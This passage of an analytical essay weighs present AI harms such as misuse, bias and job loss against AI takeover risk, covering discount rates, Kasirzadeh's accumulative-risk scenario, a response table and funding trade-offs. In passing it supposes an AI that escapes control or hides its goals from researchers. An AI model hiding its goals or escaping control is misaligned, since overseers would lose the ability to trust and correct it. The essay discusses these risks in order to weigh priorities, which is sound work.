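People who want to start with present harms don't all start with the same one. Franzen is most worried about people using AI to hurt others. Crawford and Calo wanted more research on systems already making decisions in hospitals and banks, and Mollick wants policies that keep people in work. Richards and colleagues put preventing suffering from technology that exists now or soon will ahead of preventing extinction.

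These harms all have known victims. If a faulty program sends a patient home, the patient can describe what happened and investigators can find the fault. A future victim's death is just as bad, but effort is more likely to succeed when people can see what went wrong.

Progress against misuse is also easier to measure than progress against takeover. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a cyberattack into steps and estimates how much AI helps with each, so defenders can concentrate on the steps that slow attackers down. Nobody can produce a comparable breakdown of takeover from past cases. But funders who insist on measurement may neglect risks that are hard to measure, including slow wage losses as well as takeover.

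Present harms also arrive earlier, but discounting for time has little effect on the comparison. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so a harm ten years away counts for about 90% as much as the same harm today. At the 3% that Growiec and Prettner use, it counts for about three-quarters. Neither rate comes close to offsetting a 200-fold difference in expected loss. Richards and colleagues give a better reason to favor present harms, which is that uncertainty grows so fast over time that plans for distant AI may not fit the systems people eventually build. If Christiano's figure of three years is right, though, takeover is near enough that this argument carries less weight.

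Some argue that nobody needs to work on takeover separately. On this view, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, AI becomes an existential threat only through human failings such as recklessness, greed and poor oversight. People already have good reasons to correct these failings, and doing so would deal with takeover too. Swoboda and colleagues answer that many researchers could each act sensibly and still create something dangerous together. Defenders of the argument could call that a human failing as well, but then every technological disaster is one, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. Finding out which failings matter most may require studying takeover.

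Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising existential risk may hurt work on known harms, but that prioritising known harms does not hurt work on existential risk. This is hard to defend as a claim about time and money, because an hour spent on biased software can't also be spent on preventing takeover. The claim would hold only if work on present harms did nearly as much to prevent takeover as dedicated research would, but the measures that help with both cover only part of the problem.

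The World Internet Conference avoids choosing between whole categories. It sorts situations by how urgent they are and how far their consequences could spread.

| Situation | Main response |
|---|---|
| Urgent, with fairly local effects | Stop the harm quickly and warn others |
| Slow, with widespread effects | Monitor over the long term and adjust training and job support |
| Urgent, with widespread effects that are hard to reverse | Assess the danger before release and keep ways to shut the system down |
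| Less urgent, local and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

Most fraud would belong in the first row and most job loss in the second. An AI that could help make a virus belongs in the third, alongside one that might escape control. The conference judges misuse, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing now, but wants caution about superintelligence until its developers can show that it is controllable. This is a sensible way to match responses to dangers, but it sets no numerical thresholds, so it doesn't determine how much money each row should get.

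### Could smaller harms add up to an existential one?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, challenges the distinction between present and existential harms used so far. The usual "decisive" view is that one overwhelming event, such as an AI takeover, ends or ruins humanity. The "accumulative" view is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

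Kasirzadeh imagines a global crisis in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what to believe, surveillance has reduced trust in governments, and criminals can break in through millions of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust official information, governments can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

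The main objection to the accumulative route is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection could make a collapse global, but that doesn't explain why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from COVID-19. Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one, but gives no probability for either.

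If the view is right, the expected death toll from present harms is much higher. A 0.1% chance that they will together lead to everyone's death adds eight million expected deaths, 40 times the loss from the attack in the first example. But that 0.1% is as hard to check as any estimate of the chance of takeover, so a critic who dismisses takeover as speculation can't consistently rely on this argument.

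Kasirzadeh wants "equal attention" for research on how social harms compound. This claim is about what safety researchers should study, and it doesn't mean that every present harm deserves as much money as takeover. But it gives someone worried about extinction a reason to care whether people trust their institutions and have work.

### Who is actually competing?

Labour officials, hospital regulators and alignment researchers have different skills, so most of them should carry on with their current work even if takeover became twice as worrying. An official who runs retraining schemes can't find out whether a model is hiding its goals, and a researcher who can is unlikely to know how to inspect a hospital.

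The risks also need different institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examined six catastrophic risks and found that many lie outside the control of the companies that build models. Kasirzadeh suggests central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules on nuclear weapons, along with separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings.

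Competition among the risks is strongest for resources that could be used on any of them. A legislature can spend its spare time on deepfakes or on loss of control, and a foundation can give its next million to either. For them, what the next hour or dollar would achieve matters more than the total size of each risk. A foundation should also consider what others already fund. Governments have long funded labour ministries and hospital regulators, so a private grant may achieve more on a problem no public body is responsible for, although that could be true of biased software as well as takeover.

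Over a longer period, more resources can be moved from one risk to another. Ministries and regulators draw on the same national budget, and a student choosing a first job could become a hospital inspector or an alignment researcher. Price adds that dividing the work too strictly can be inefficient, and argues that limited time and money are a reason for people who study near and distant risks to work together.

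Some safety spending comes from a company's own resources rather than from public budgets or philanthropy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that a company can use computing power for safety that would otherwise go to its other research or to its customers.

### Would agreeing on the risks end the dispute?

Grunewald came to think that arguing about whether one risk distracts from another was itself a distraction, and that people should debate the risks instead. If everyone agreed on how large the risks were, Grunewald argued, the dispute about distraction would end.

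People would largely agree on how much priority to give AI takeover if they all thought the risk was very low or very high. Nobody would defend spending legislative time on takeover if everybody knew it was practically impossible, and hardly anyone would object to making it a priority if everybody put the chance of human extinction within a few decades above 10%.

In between, agreement on the size of the risk would settle less than Grunewald expected. Two people who both put the risk at 1% could still disagree about whether research reduces it, and in Jones's model the answer can be the difference between spending 15.8% of GDP and spending nothing. They could also disagree about how much future people count or whether the field already has enough money. Critics who say that warnings help companies escape regulation could keep saying so whatever the size of the risk. Whether coverage of takeover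 displaces coverage of fraud is a factual question that doesn't depend on which risk is larger, though agreement would change whether people minded the displacement.

People can also agree on what to do next without agreeing on the risks. Suppose 100 units of effort are divided between loss of control and misuse. One person thinks loss of control is three times as important and wants it to get 75 units, while another thinks the two are equally important and wants it to get 50. Both should want to give loss of control more if it now gets 20, and less if it now gets 90. They disagree about whether to increase or reduce its share only when it now gets between 50 and 75. Finding out how much effort each risk receives today could therefore settle some of these arguments sooner than further debate about the probability of takeover.
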